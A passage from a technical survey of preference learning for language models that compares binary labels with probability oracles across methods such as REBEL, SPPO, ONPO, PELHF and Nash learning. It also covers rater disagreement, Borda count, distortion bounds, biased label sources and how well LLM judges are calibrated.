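averages to exactly ln(p/(1 − p)), where an empty sum counts as zero. This takes about 3.8 queries on average at a preference probability of 0.7, but about 150 at 0.993. The unbiased estimate exists, but lopsided pairs are as expensive as before.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give a convenient way to sort training objectives by this property. They define a policy's h-win rate as the average of h(P(y ≻ y′ | x)) over prompts, the policy's responses and an opponent's responses, where h is any increasing function. If h is the identity, this is the ordinary win rate, and one label per pair estimates it without bias. If h is the logit and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the h-win rate is the policy's average reward minus the opponent's, so maximising it is the same as maximising reward. They credit the logit result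 to Azar and colleagues (2023), who also proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which uses the identity.

Reward-based RLHF can use the logit because it fits one reward function to labels from many pairs. Without Bradley–Terry, there is no such function to fit, and the choice of h also affects which response is best. Suppose one response beats half of its opponents with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.3, while a second response beats all of them with probability 0.7. The second has the higher ordinary win rate (0.7 against 0.645), but the first has the higher average logit (1.87 against 0.85). These probabilities couldn't occur together under Bradley–Terry. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, when Bradley–Terry holds and there is no KL penalty, all increasing h have the same best policy.

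### Checking the substitution in REBEL

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, apply the linear rule directly. Their basic method improves a policy π_t by regression. It draws two responses y and y′ to each prompt and looks for a new policy π that satisfies, as nearly as possible,

(1/η) [ ln(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − ln(π(y′|x)/π_t(y′|x)) ] = r(x,y) − r(x,y′).

Taking the difference between two responses removes the normalising constant, which would require a sum over every possible response.

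An appendix extends the method to general preferences. It replaces the reward of a response with its performance against the current policy. The learner draws a third response y″ from π_t, and the right-hand side becomes

l(x,y,y″) − l(x,y′,y″), where l = 2P − 1.

The average of the targets minimises a squared loss, so the third response can differ each time, and the regression averages over opponents automatically. For the same reason, the learner can replace the two values of l with 0/1 labels.

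In the appendix, the replacement is printed as o(y,y′) − o(y′,y″), where the label o(y,y′) is 1 if the judge prefers y to y′. The first label should compare y with y″ instead, because when y and y′ are the same response, the left-hand side of the regression is zero, but the printed target averages one half minus that response's win rate. For the three responses above, with y = a, y′ = b and y″ = c, the correct difference in probability is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3. The printed version gives 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, which has the wrong sign.

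The target also needs a factor of 2. The appendix first gives the label a mean of P and later a mean of l, but l can be negative and so can't be the mean of a 0/1 label. Since l = 2P − 1, the correct replacement is

2 [ o(y,y″) − o(y′,y″) ].

Leaving out the 2 is harmless by comparison, because it only halves the learning rate η.

The corrected labels are unbiased but noisy. For responses a and b and an opponent that picks each response equally often, the target averages 0.33. Its variance is 1.94 with labels and 0.44 with exact probabilities, which still vary with the opponent's response. A learner that uses labels therefore needs about 4.5 times as many samples for the same accuracy.

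This cost is confined to one term of the guarantee. After T rounds, the average of the policies has a duality gap of at most

4A √(ln|𝒴|/T) + 2 √(10 C ε),

measured on the scale of l, which doubles the gap defined above. Here |𝒴| is the number of possible responses, A bounds the size of the fitted advantages, and ε is the mean squared error of the regression. C is the largest ratio between the probability that any policy could give a response and the probability that the sampling distribution for y′ gives it. Labels and probabilities differ only in how many samples they take to reach a given ε. But ε has to be very small. If the sampling distribution picks 1,000 responses equally often, C is 1,000, and ε must be a millionth to bring the second term down to 0.2. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this coverage condition is much stronger than the one they need when a reward exists, because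 the learner has to hold its own against every possible opponent.

### Self-Play Preference Optimization

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, start from a classical algorithm for two-player games. Let w_t(y) be the win rate of response y against the current policy. The multiplicative update is

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) exp(η w_t(y)).

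Responses that beat the current policy become more likely, and the next round measures win rates against the new policy.

The exponential might seem to break the linear rule. For a win rate of 0.6 and η = 1, the correct factor is e^0.6 = 1.82, but the average of e raised to a 0/1 label is 2.03. SPPO avoids the problem because it fits the logarithm of the update. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw K responses to each prompt from the current policy.
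2. Compare the responses with each other, and average the results for each response to get an estimated win rate ŵ.
3. Fit the next policy by minimising the average of [ ln(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − η(ŵ − ½) ]².

The estimate appears linearly in step 3, so labels would give the same target on average. The exact update also requires the logarithm of the normalising constant, which is the only nonlinear quantity. Estimating it from B extra responses takes on the order of KB oracle calls. Wu and colleagues instead set it to η/2, which is where the ½ in step 3 comes from. That value is exact only when every response has a win rate of one half, and is otherwise too small.

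### How noisy is a win rate from five opponents?

Response a has a win rate of 0.6 against the policy that picks all three responses equally often, since (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.4)/3 = 0.6. Suppose the learner estimates this win rate from five opponents drawn at random from that policy. If the oracle returns one binary label per opponent, each label is 1 with probability 0.6, so the variance of the average is 0.6 × 0.4/5 = 0.048 and the standard deviation is 0.22. If the oracle returns exact probabilities, only the choice of opponents is random. The values 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4 have a variance of 0.047, so the variance of the average is 0.0093 and the standard deviation is 0.097.

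The estimate from labels falls below one half 32% of the time, and the update then lowers the probability of *a* when it should raise it. With probabilities, this happens 13% of the time. The learner would need labels from about 26 opponents to match the precision of five probabilities.

The benefit of probabilities depends on how much the opponents differ:

| Preference probabilities against the opponents | Standard deviation with 5 labels | Standard deviation with 5 probabilities |
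|---|---|---|
| 0.6 against all | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.9 or 0.4, equally often | 0.22 | 0.097 |
| 1 against 60% of them, 0 against the rest | 0.22 | 0.22 |

In the last row, the judge is deterministic for each pair and a label already contains everything there is to know about it.

Comparing all K responses with each other takes on the order of K² oracle calls. For K = 5, there are ten pairs, so the roughly 60,000 prompts in the experiments would require about 600,000 comparisons. At 10 cents each, the low end of the prices quoted earlier for human annotation, these would cost about $60,000. The learner also can't reuse old comparisons freely, because they measure win rates against a policy it has since replaced.

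Wu and colleagues instead used PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters trained on human preferences. PairRM gives each pair a score s, and the logistic function turns it into a probability. The scores need not be consistent with any reward function, so PairRM can represent cyclic preferences. The training algorithm uses the model as a probability oracle, though PairRM's probabilities are estimates learned from data.

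Unlike in the theory, the K opponents in the practical version of SPPO include the response itself, which counts as a tie. With K = 5, a response that beats the others 60% of the time gets an average estimate of 0.58. The practical version also trains on only two of the five responses, which it selects by their average score s. Because the score is a logit, this selection depends nonlinearly on the preference probability, and replacing that probability with single labels would introduce bias.

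In one experiment, Wu and colleagues used two responses instead of five to estimate win rates. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, was 28.26% with two and 28.53% with five. They conclude that SPPO is robust to noise in the estimate. However, both versions selected their two training responses from all five. Both also used PairRM's probabilities, so the experiment doesn't test what would happen with sampled labels.

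### What the convergence theorem assumes

The theorem for SPPO states that the average of the policies from T rounds has a duality gap of order 1/√T. It assumes that η is of order 1/√T and that the regression recovers the exact multiplicative update in every round, which requires exact win rates, the correct normalising constant and a policy class flexible enough to fit them.

The experiments ran three rounds with η = 1,000. At that setting, a response with an estimated win rate of 0.9 has a target of 400 in step 3, which means multiplying its probability by e^400. Since a probability can't exceed 1, this is possible only if the response's initial probability is below e^−400. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the experimental results, whatever kind of oracle supplies the win rates.

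The word "average" in the theorem is also important. When the von Neumann winner π* uses every response, as in the cycle above, it ties with every policy. The exact multiplicative update then changes the distance from π* to the current policy by

KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) − KL(π*‖π_t) = ln E[exp(η w_t(y))] − η/2,

where y comes from π_t. The average win rate of a policy against itself is one half, so the right-hand side is never negative, and it is positive unless all win rates are equal. Every update moves the policy further from the winner. Starting from equal probabilities with η = 1, for example, the first update raises the probability of a from 33% to 37%, although the winner picks a only 29% of the time. The policies circle around π*, and only their average approaches it. In practice, developers keep the last policy and not the average. That is reasonable if preferences are close to transitive,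 but then a method designed for cycles has less to offer.

### Where other self-play methods get their probabilities

Swamy and colleagues (2024) developed a closely related method, Self-play Preference Optimization (SPO), for robotics and games. It also uses the win rate against the current policy as a reward, which it passes to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. According to Ye and colleagues, the theory assumes that the learner can observe the preference probability for each pair. The reward is an average of those probabilities, so by the linear rule a sampled label would be an unbiased but noisier substitute for each probability.

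Ye and colleagues describe both IPO and Nash-MD (Munos and colleagues, 2023) as optimising against a known preference function. IPO maximises the win rate against a fixed policy μ, minus a KL penalty. This is a simpler task than finding the von Neumann winner. If μ picks the three responses equally often and the penalty is negligible, IPO learns to always pick response a, which loses to response c 60% of the time. Nash-MD solves the two-player game with a KL penalty. Wu and colleagues note that its last policy converges to the equilibrium, so the learner doesn't have to average its policies, but that this guarantee is for policies that store a separate probability for every response.

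Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, aim for faster convergence. In each round, their algorithm ONPO updates the policy as if the win rates will be the same as in the last round, then corrects the update once it has seen the actual win rates. The prediction is usually good because the policy changes slowly. They state that after T rounds the duality gap of the average policy is at most 4√D/T, compared with 4√D/√T for the ordinary update. D is the largest KL divergence of any policy from the initial one. If the initial policy picks each of 1,000 responses equally often, D is ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

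The 1/T rate is plausible, but the constant can't be right when D is large. Suppose one of the 1,000 responses always beats the other 999, which tie with each other. At the theorem's learning rate, η = ½, each round adds ¼ to the log-odds of the best response, which start at −6.9. The policy therefore needs about 28 rounds before it picks that response half the time. For large T, the duality gap of the average policy is about 27/T, which exceeds the stated bound of 10.5/T. Replacing √D with D gives a bound of 27.6/T, which the usual analysis of such algorithms also implies. The improvement is still large, since reaching a gap of 0.1 takes up to 276 rounds with the corrected bound and about 11,000 with the ordinary update.

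The theorem assumes exact win rates, but the implementation needs only labels. The regression target should be η(w(y) − w(y′)), the difference between the two responses' win rates against the policy that produced them. Zhang and colleagues show that the learner can ask the judge to compare y with y′ and use η/2 as the target for the winner over the loser. The two losses have the same minimiser because the log-ratio on the left-hand side splits into one term for y and another for y′, so each response can serve as the random opponent of the other. The learner therefore needs only one label per pair and no third response. Both responses must come from the policy whose win rates it needs, whereas REBEL's three-response version allows y′ to come from another source.

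Here, replacing probabilities with binary labels may worsen the guarantee by more than a constant factor. The proof of the faster 1/T rate relies on the win rates changing little when the policy changes little. Label noise makes the estimated win rates vary from one round to the next even when the policy doesn't change. The proof therefore fails unless the learner collects enough labels in each round to keep that variation small.

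### Learning the preference function from labels

The methods above optimise against a source of preferences and leave open where it comes from. Ye and colleagues study the other half of the problem, in which the learner has n labelled pairs and has to estimate the preference function first. They assume that the true function belongs to a known class 𝒫. Their offline algorithm, Pessimistic Equilibrium Learning from Human Feedback (PELHF), works as follows:

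1. Find the function P̂ in 𝒫 that makes the labels most probable.
2. Keep every function whose squared differences from P̂, added up over the n pairs, are at most β²/2, where β² = 2 ln(|𝒫|/δ).
3. Choose the policy that does best when both the opponent and the remaining preference function are as unfavourable as possible.

The value of the game includes a KL penalty for each player. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's worst result against any opponent falls short of the equilibrium value by at most

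4β √(C/n).

C is the largest ratio, over all preference functions and opponents, between two errors that a wrong function would make. The numerator is the function's squared average error when the von Neumann winner meets the opponent, and the denominator is its mean squared error on pairs like those in the dataset. For a million candidate functions and δ = 0.05, β is 5.8, so limiting the shortfall to 0.1 requires about 54,000 × C labels.

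The learner never inverts a link function, so the slope bound α doesn't appear and errors in probability aren't amplified. If a learned preference function is within e of the truth for every pair, a von Neumann winner of the learned game has a duality gap of at most 2e in the true game. Rounding every probability to two decimals therefore produces a gap of at most 0.01, however lopsided the preferences, whereas the same rounding can make a reward difference inferred through a link function infinite.

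Coverage is the weak point, because the dataset has to be informative about comparisons between the winner and every opponent, not just about the winner's own responses. Ye and colleagues doubt that this is realistic for language models. They measured a KL divergence of 456 between the responses of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 2-billion-parameter one, so data from one provide little information about the other.

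Exact probabilities wouldn't necessarily improve this bound. A candidate function that is wrong only about rare pairs can agree with every exact answer in a dataset, and n exact answers rule out only candidates that are wrong on more than about a fraction ln(|𝒫|/δ)/n of the pairs. The mean squared error could still be of that order, the same order that labels achieve. For classes with more structure, such as linear functions, a few exact answers determine the rest, so exact probabilities do improve on labels.

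Because of the coverage problem, Ye and colleagues also propose an online algorithm with two policies. The main policy plays the equilibrium of the current estimate, and the second is chosen to produce responses whose comparison with the main policy is most uncertain. The algorithm runs for T rounds and uses 18T ln(2T|𝒫|/δ)/ε² labels in each, where T must be at least twice a complexity measure similar to the eluder dimension. With T = 20, ε = 0.1 and the same class as before, the total is about 15 million labels.

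Ye and colleagues assume that the learner can compute the equilibrium for any estimated preference function. Self-play methods do roughly that, so the two lines of work can be combined. Labels from people train a preference model, which then serves as a probability oracle for self-play.

| Method | What its theory takes from the oracle | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | A known preference function | Best response to a fixed policy |
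| SPO | The preference probability for each pair | Average policy approaches the von Neumann winner |
| Nash-MD | A known preference function | Last policy converges in the KL-regularised game |
| SPPO | Exact win rates | Gap of order 1/√T for the average policy |
| ONPO | Exact win rates, though the implementation uses labels | Gap of order 1/T for the average policy |
| REBEL | Probabilities or labels, with regression error ε | Gap of order 1/√T + √(Cε) for the average policy |
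| PELHF | n sampled labels | Shortfall of at most 4β√(C/n) |

### Correcting an overconfident preference model

A preference model that replaces human judges can be wrong in ways that don't average out. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that when two responses mean almost the same thing, PairRM often gives one a probability near 0 or 1 of beating the other. SPPO then trains the policy to make one of them much more likely than the other. Sampled human labels would cause less trouble here, because if people see no difference between two responses and choose at random, their labels are noisy but the average update is zero.

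S-SPPO shrinks the probabilities towards one half according to a similarity S between 0 and 1, which a separate text-embedding model supplies. For a single pair, the calibrated probability is

½ + (1 − S)(P − ½).

Calibration changes a probability of 0.98 to 0.524 when the two responses have a similarity of 0.95. Similarity is the same in both directions, so the two calibrated probabilities for a pair still add up to one and the game remains symmetric. Chen and colleagues infer that the average policy converges to the equilibrium at the same 1/√T rate as in SPPO.

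But the equilibrium of the calibrated game can be far from the original equilibrium. Suppose that a and b in the earlier cycle have a similarity of 0.9 and the other pairs have none. The probability that a beats b drops from 0.9 to 0.54, and the von Neumann winner changes from picking c 57% of the time to picking a 59% of the time. This is an improvement if 0.54 is closer to what people think, but if they really do prefer a 90% of the time, the new policy has a duality gap of 0.21. A strong preference between similar responses can be real. For example, two solutions to a mathematics problem can have very similar embeddings because they differ by only one sign, although only one is correct.

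The training target also doesn't match the calibrated game exactly. It multiplies a response's average win margin by one minus its average similarity to its opponents, instead of calibrating each pair and then averaging. Suppose a response has two opponents. One is a near copy with S = 1, which the response beats with probability 0.9 according to the model. The other is unrelated and ties with the response. Calibrating each pair gives a win rate of 0.5, as it should. Multiplying the averages gives 0.6, so half of the spurious advantage over the near copy remains.

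## What if raters disagree or the oracle is biased?

Suppose a probability oracle returns 0.464 for response A over response B. This could describe one person who picks A 46.4% of the time, or a population in which 46.4% of people always pick A and everyone else always picks B. Real datasets probably mix the two. If each pair gets one label from a randomly chosen rater, the label favors A with probability 0.464 in every case, so we can't tell from the label which description is right.

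### A probability that points the wrong way

Let 40% of raters value A over B by 4, and let the other 60% value B over A by 2. Each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, so raters in the first group pick A with probability σ(4) = 0.982 and those in the second with probability σ(−2) = 0.119. The preference probability for A is

0.4 × 0.982 + 0.6 × 0.119 = 0.464.

The mean reward difference is 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4, which favours A. But a learner that applies the inverse link to 0.464 gets −0.14, which favours B. Neither more labels nor a probability oracle corrects this error, because more labels only bring the learner's estimate closer to 0.464, and the oracle returns 0.464 directly.

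This happens because the logistic function is nearly flat where preferences are strong, so making a strong preference stronger barely changes the average probability. If the first group preferred A by 2 instead of 4, the mean difference would fall from 0.4 to −0.4, but the preference probability would fall only from 0.464 to 0.424.

Several labels from the same rater on the same question distinguish the two readings. Two independent labels would agree about 50% of the time if a single inconsistent judge produced the 0.464, and 86% of the time in the divided population.

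Detecting disagreement is easier than recovering the mean reward difference. With m labels per rater, the learner can estimate only the first m moments of the distribution of individual preference probabilities. Three labels per rater are enough if there are exactly two groups, but no fixed number works for every population. In theory, the learner can use the stopping rule from the previous section, questioning each rater until that rater has given both answers, and then average the estimated log-odds over raters. But this takes about 27 questions per rater in the example, and raters who remember their earlier answers won't answer independently. It would also never stop for a rater with no noise, who always gives the same answer.

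Collecting labels from one rater on many different pairs is more practical. If the dataset records who gave each label, the learner can fit a separate reward function for each rater or group.

### Hidden context and Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed. In their model, a response a has utility u(a,z) in hidden context z, and the rater always picks the response with the higher utility, so all the randomness in the labels comes from z.

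Their main theorem is that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on such labels ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs and a model flexible enough to give each response any reward. When the likelihood is maximised (ignoring a small regularisation term), each response's fitted probabilities of beating the others add up to the same total as the observed ones. A response with a higher fitted reward has a higher fitted total, so it also has a higher Borda count.

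Borda count can disagree with average utility even when the majority is right about every pair. Here is an example with three responses:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of raters | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Utility for 40% of raters | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average utility | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.30 |

A majority prefers a to b, a to c and b to c, which is also the order of the average utilities. But b never comes last, so it has the highest Borda count and the highest learned reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist. They also point out that raters can gain by lying under Borda count. If the 60% claimed to prefer c to b, b's Borda count would drop to 0.43 and a would win.

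They give one condition under which the learned order matches average utility. The deviations of each response's utility from its average must be independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response, and small differences between deviations must be possible. Ordinary random noise satisfies this condition. If B is worth the same to everyone, the divided population above doesn't, because the raters' deviations are much larger for the other response than for B.

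In general, no algorithm can recover even the order of the average utilities from these comparisons, however many it has. For example, with noise-free raters, reducing the first group's preference for A from 4 to 1 changes no label but changes the mean difference from 0.4 to −0.8, which reverses the order.

Average utility isn't obviously the right target, though. The paper gives the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly too wealthy to need information about a grant for low-income students. Under Borda count, the chatbot leaves out the grant, while under average utility it would mention it. But the paper also warns that giving full weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous, since a small group with strong enough preferences could outweigh everyone else.

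As a remedy, the paper proposes learning a distribution of utilities for each response. On a dataset that mixes labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, the responses themselves explained 0.53 of the variance, compared with 0.89 and 0.77 for the two halves separately. When responses were scored by a low quantile of the distribution, the version with a categorical distribution preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on 13.4% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell by two points. The method works with one label per pair because it assumes that a response has the same distribution of utility in every comparison. A wide distribution can come from disagreement or from raters finding the response hard to judge, and the method can't distinguish the two.

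### How much utility can disagreement cost?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) also models each rater as noisy. Rater i has utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y))), so a larger β means less noise. The paper defines a method's distortion as the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns, for the worst-case population.

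With one comparison per rater and many possible responses, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

The proof constructs a population in which every preference probability is exactly one half. For β = 5, let about 2.5% of raters value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, and let the rest value a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The average utility of a is then 0.0247, about 2.5 times that of any other response. Each binary label is a fair coin flip, and a probability oracle would return 0.5 for every pair, so neither kind of feedback can identify a as the response with the highest average utility.

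The loss in that population is tiny in absolute terms, but the same construction can produce a larger one. If 44% of raters value a at 1 and the rest value everything else at 0.4, all the probabilities are again about one half, but the average utility is 0.44 for a and 0.22 for the others.

The bound is achievable. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for the von Neumann winner among policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy, has exactly this distortion. The proof is short:

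1. The logistic function lies between two straight lines over the relevant range. The preference probability of x over y is therefore at most ½ + β(L·U(x) − ℓ·U(y)), where U is average utility, L = ¼ is the slope at zero and ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β is the average slope up to β.
2. The Nash policy beats or ties with every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility.
3. So L times the Nash policy's average utility is at least ℓ times the highest achievable one, and the ratio is at most L/ℓ, which equals the bound above.

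Ordinary RLHF has higher worst-case distortion than the best method. With no KL constraint, its distortion is at most (L/ℓ)², and for large β it is at least about β, twice the best method's limit.

| β | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
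| 10 | 0.99995 | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantee gets worse as raters become more reliable, because their choices then reveal less about how strongly they feel. In the bound for Nash learning, sampling noise adds only an error that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. Exact probabilities would remove that error but not the distortion.

With a KL constraint, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in β. Gölz and colleagues use an example with three responses, a, b and c, illustrated here with β = 10. 0.1% of raters value b at 1 and a and c at 0, while everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Response a is worth about 100 times as much as b on average, but b beats c slightly more often than a does, because the 0.1% almost always choose b over c. If c appears in the comparisons more than about 1,100 times as often as a or b, the reward model ranks b above a. This ranking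 does no harm when the policy can choose c. If the reference policy almost never produces c, the constraint forces a choice between a and b, and RLHF picks b. Nash learning would compare a with b directly, and a wins 73% of those comparisons.

That example needs a large mismatch between the responses people compared and those the policy can produce. The paper leaves open how bad RLHF can be when the two match.

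The lower bound for arbitrary methods applies only when each rater makes one comparison. If raters make more than one, a method could look for correlations between the same rater's answers. The bound still holds for common voting rules, including Borda count and the von Neumann winner, because they don't use information about which rater gave which label.

### When the oracle's average is wrong

Even if everyone agrees about the target, the oracle may be biased. Suppose a response should be preferred with probability 0.60, but raters pick it with probability 0.65 because they tend to favour longer responses. The inferred reward difference is then 0.62 instead of 0.41. Averaging more labels makes the estimate more precise without moving it towards 0.41. After about 91 labels, the standard error of the average falls to 0.05, the same size as the bias in the probability, and beyond that point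 the bias is the larger source of error.

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, work out what bias does to regret. In each of K episodes, the learner runs its policy and a fixed reference policy, and M sources each give one 0/1 label on the resulting pair of trajectories. An ideal oracle would prefer the learner's trajectory with probability p*ₖ, but source m does so with probability pₖᵐ. For every source, the total deviation is at most ω:

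Σₖ |pₖᵐ − p*ₖ| ≤ ω.

Regret here is the shortfall in the ideal probability of beating the reference policy. When the learner knows how the environment behaves, the regret of their algorithm is at most of order

d√(K/M) + dω,

ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of reward features. Additional sources reduce the noise in the first term but not the bias in the second. If the learner also has to learn the environment, there is a further term of order √K that doesn't shrink with M, because all the sources label the same pair of trajectories. The paper's abstract leaves this term out.

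They also prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order max{√(K/M), ω} on some problem. The proof for ω uses two actions, one that beats the reference with probability ½ + ω/K and one that beats it with probability ½, but every source answers with a fair coin flip. The sources' deviation from the true probabilities adds up to at most ω. The learner can't tell which action is better, so on average it picks the wrong one half the time and loses ω/2. A probability oracle with the same bias would return 0.5 for both actions, so exact answers can remove the noise term but not the ω term.

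Ignoring the bias can lead to much higher regret. Suppose a learner pools all the labels, fits them by least squares, and uses confidence sets that allow only for random noise. The true preferences can then fall outside the confidence set, in which case the learner's optimism leads it to act on a wrong estimate for many episodes. Shi and colleagues state that its regret can reach order min{ω√K, K}. With K = 10,000, M = 4 and ω = 10, that is about 1,000, compared with 60 for the bound above, ignoring constants and dimension. They take the key step of the proof from earlier work on bandits with corrupted rewards instead of constructing the bad case themselves.

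The algorithm gives less weight to comparisons about which the remaining candidate reward functions disagree most, so a biased label on an unfamiliar pair can't move the estimate far. The learner needs an upper bound on ω to set the weights, and the guarantee no longer holds if the true value is larger than that bound.

The budget suits bias that is rare or fades. A rater who always favours length deviates by a similar amount in every episode, so ω grows in proportion to K and the bound on regret becomes linear in K. For example, a constant deviation of 0.05 gives ω = 500 after 10,000 episodes. The actual regret may be lower, because a bias that never changes which policy is best can be harmless, but the theorem doesn't guarantee lower regret.

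Adding more sources of labels reduces bias only if their errors differ. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, a single 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences matched the human labels better than a majority vote of eight language-model judges.

### Do model judges report human vote shares?

It is easy to use a language model as a probability oracle. A developer can ask it for a probability, read the probabilities it assigns to the answers "A" and "B", or sample many verdicts and count them. The result may not be close to the share of people who prefer a response.

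In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this for two small models, on 1,000 pairs with ten votes each. They also trained the models to report better probabilities. In the most successful method, the model states a probability p, receives a single 0/1 label y, and gets the reward 1 − (p − y)². If the label is 1 with probability p*, the expected reward is 1 − (p − p*)² − p*(1 − p*), which is highest at p = p*. Sampled labels are therefore enough to train a probability oracle.

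| Model and method | Mean squared error | Agreement with the majority | Average effect of swapping the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, stated probability | 0.126 | 78% | 0.22 |
| Gemma-2-9B, answer probabilities | 0.116 | 81% | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-9B, answer probabilities, rescaled | 0.084 | 81% | 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B, trained | 0.076 | 87% | 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, stated probability | 0.182 | 67% | 0.35 |
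| Qwen-2.5-7B, answer probabilities | 0.178 | 74% | 0.34 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, answer probabilities, rescaled | 0.117 | 74% | 0.20 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained | 0.089 | 86% | 0.10 |

The last column shows how far the sum of P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ A) is from one when the developer presents the responses in both orders. For an untrained Qwen model the gap is about a third, so its raw answers violate a basic assumption about preference probabilities. Averaging over both orders makes the probabilities add up to one, but they may still be wrong.

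Rescaling divides the model's log-odds by one constant, fitted on separate data. It accounts for most of the reduction in squared error relative to the raw answer probabilities, so much of the initial error was overconfidence. Training helps more with choosing the right response, which rescaling can't affect. Even after training, the typical error is large. The mean squared error of 0.076 corresponds to an error of about 0.28 in the probability, and sampling noise in the ten votes explains at most 0.025 of the 0.076.

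Li and colleagues generated these votes by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge each pair while playing randomly chosen personas. They also tested on human labels, with three annotators per pair, but reported only agreement with the majority, which was 73% for the trained Gemma model and 66% for GPT-4. The study shows that a model can learn the vote shares of some population, but it doesn't measure how closely the learned shares match human vote shares.

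Direct comparisons with people are less encouraging. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the spread of an LLM judge's scores with the spread of human judgements on 961 items from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark. The correlation was weak in most settings, and absent when Llama-3.1-8B compared responses in pairs. Even a strong correlation wouldn't have shown that the judge had captured people's preferences, because, as *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) notes, vote shares of 0.2 and 0.8 have the same variance but opposite majorities.

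*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) looked at vote shares themselves, for pairs of persuasive arguments. The judge's choices correlated at 0.49 with the share of people who preferred an argument, and they matched the human majority 72% of the time. The task was hard for people too, since two human annotators agreed on only 56% of pairs.

### When is a biased probability worth more than an unbiased label?

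If an oracle's probability for a pair is off by b, its squared error is b² however often the learner asks. The average of m unbiased labels has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/m, where p is the true probability. The biased probability is therefore the better estimate when m is less than p(1 − p)/b².

| Preference probability | Labels needed to match an error of 0.05 | An error of 0.10 | An error of 0.28 |
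|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 25 | 3.2 |
| 0.70 | 84 | 21 | 2.7 |
| 0.90 | 36 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 1 | 0.1 |

The last column roughly corresponds to the best model judge in the previous table, if that judge's error were the same for every pair. A probability from the judge would then be worth about three human labels on a contested pair and less than one on a pair where nearly everyone agrees.

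This comparison makes the biased oracle look better than it is. If the annotators in *STATe-of-Thoughts* had to pick one of the two arguments, their 56% agreement implies that p(1 − p) averages 0.22. An oracle that always returned 0.5 would then have a mean squared error of only 0.03, about the same as averaging seven human labels on each pair. It would also be perfectly calibrated if the order of the responses were random. But a learner could learn nothing from it, whereas it could eventually learn which arguments people prefer from single labels on many pairs.

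The effect of a judge's errors on a reward model depends on whether they cancel across pairs. Suppose the reward is linear in ten features, the feature differences follow a standard normal distribution, and most pairs are close to evenly matched. A judge returns exact Bradley–Terry probabilities for a reward that is correct except that its weight on length is 0.2 too high. Ten suitable answers are enough to recover all the judge's weights, with a total squared error of 0.04. With n unbiased binary labels, each estimated weight has a variance of about 4/(n − 11), so the total error is lower than the judge's only when n exceeds about 1,000. For the weight on length alone, about 110 labels are enough.

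A developer with a few hundred labels would therefore do better overall with the judge, but the resulting policy would favour length too much. A weak KL penalty makes this worse. At η = 5, the extra weight of 0.2 multiplies the odds of a response by e (about 2.7) for each unit of length.

The two sources can usually be combined by using human labels to correct the judge. For evaluation, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates a judge's error rates on human-labelled examples and uses them to adjust the judge's results. The adjusted results didn't always have lower variance than human labels alone. The method assumes that the error rates stay the same on new data and that people don't disagree, so it excludes the contested pairs where a probability would be most useful.

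*DIAL* (2026) uses model judges to choose a small space of possible scores, then uses human comparisons to find the best point in that space. Its theorem concerns a trade-off, since a smaller space leaves fewer numbers to estimate but may not contain the right scores. By standard large-sample theory, fitting a separate score for each of N items to n human comparisons adds about (N − 1)/(2n) to the expected log loss. Fitting only k coordinates in the judges' space adds about k/(2n), plus a fixed error Δ if that space doesn't contain the right scores. For 50 items, one coordinate and Δ = 0.01, the judges help until there are about 2,400 human comparisons.
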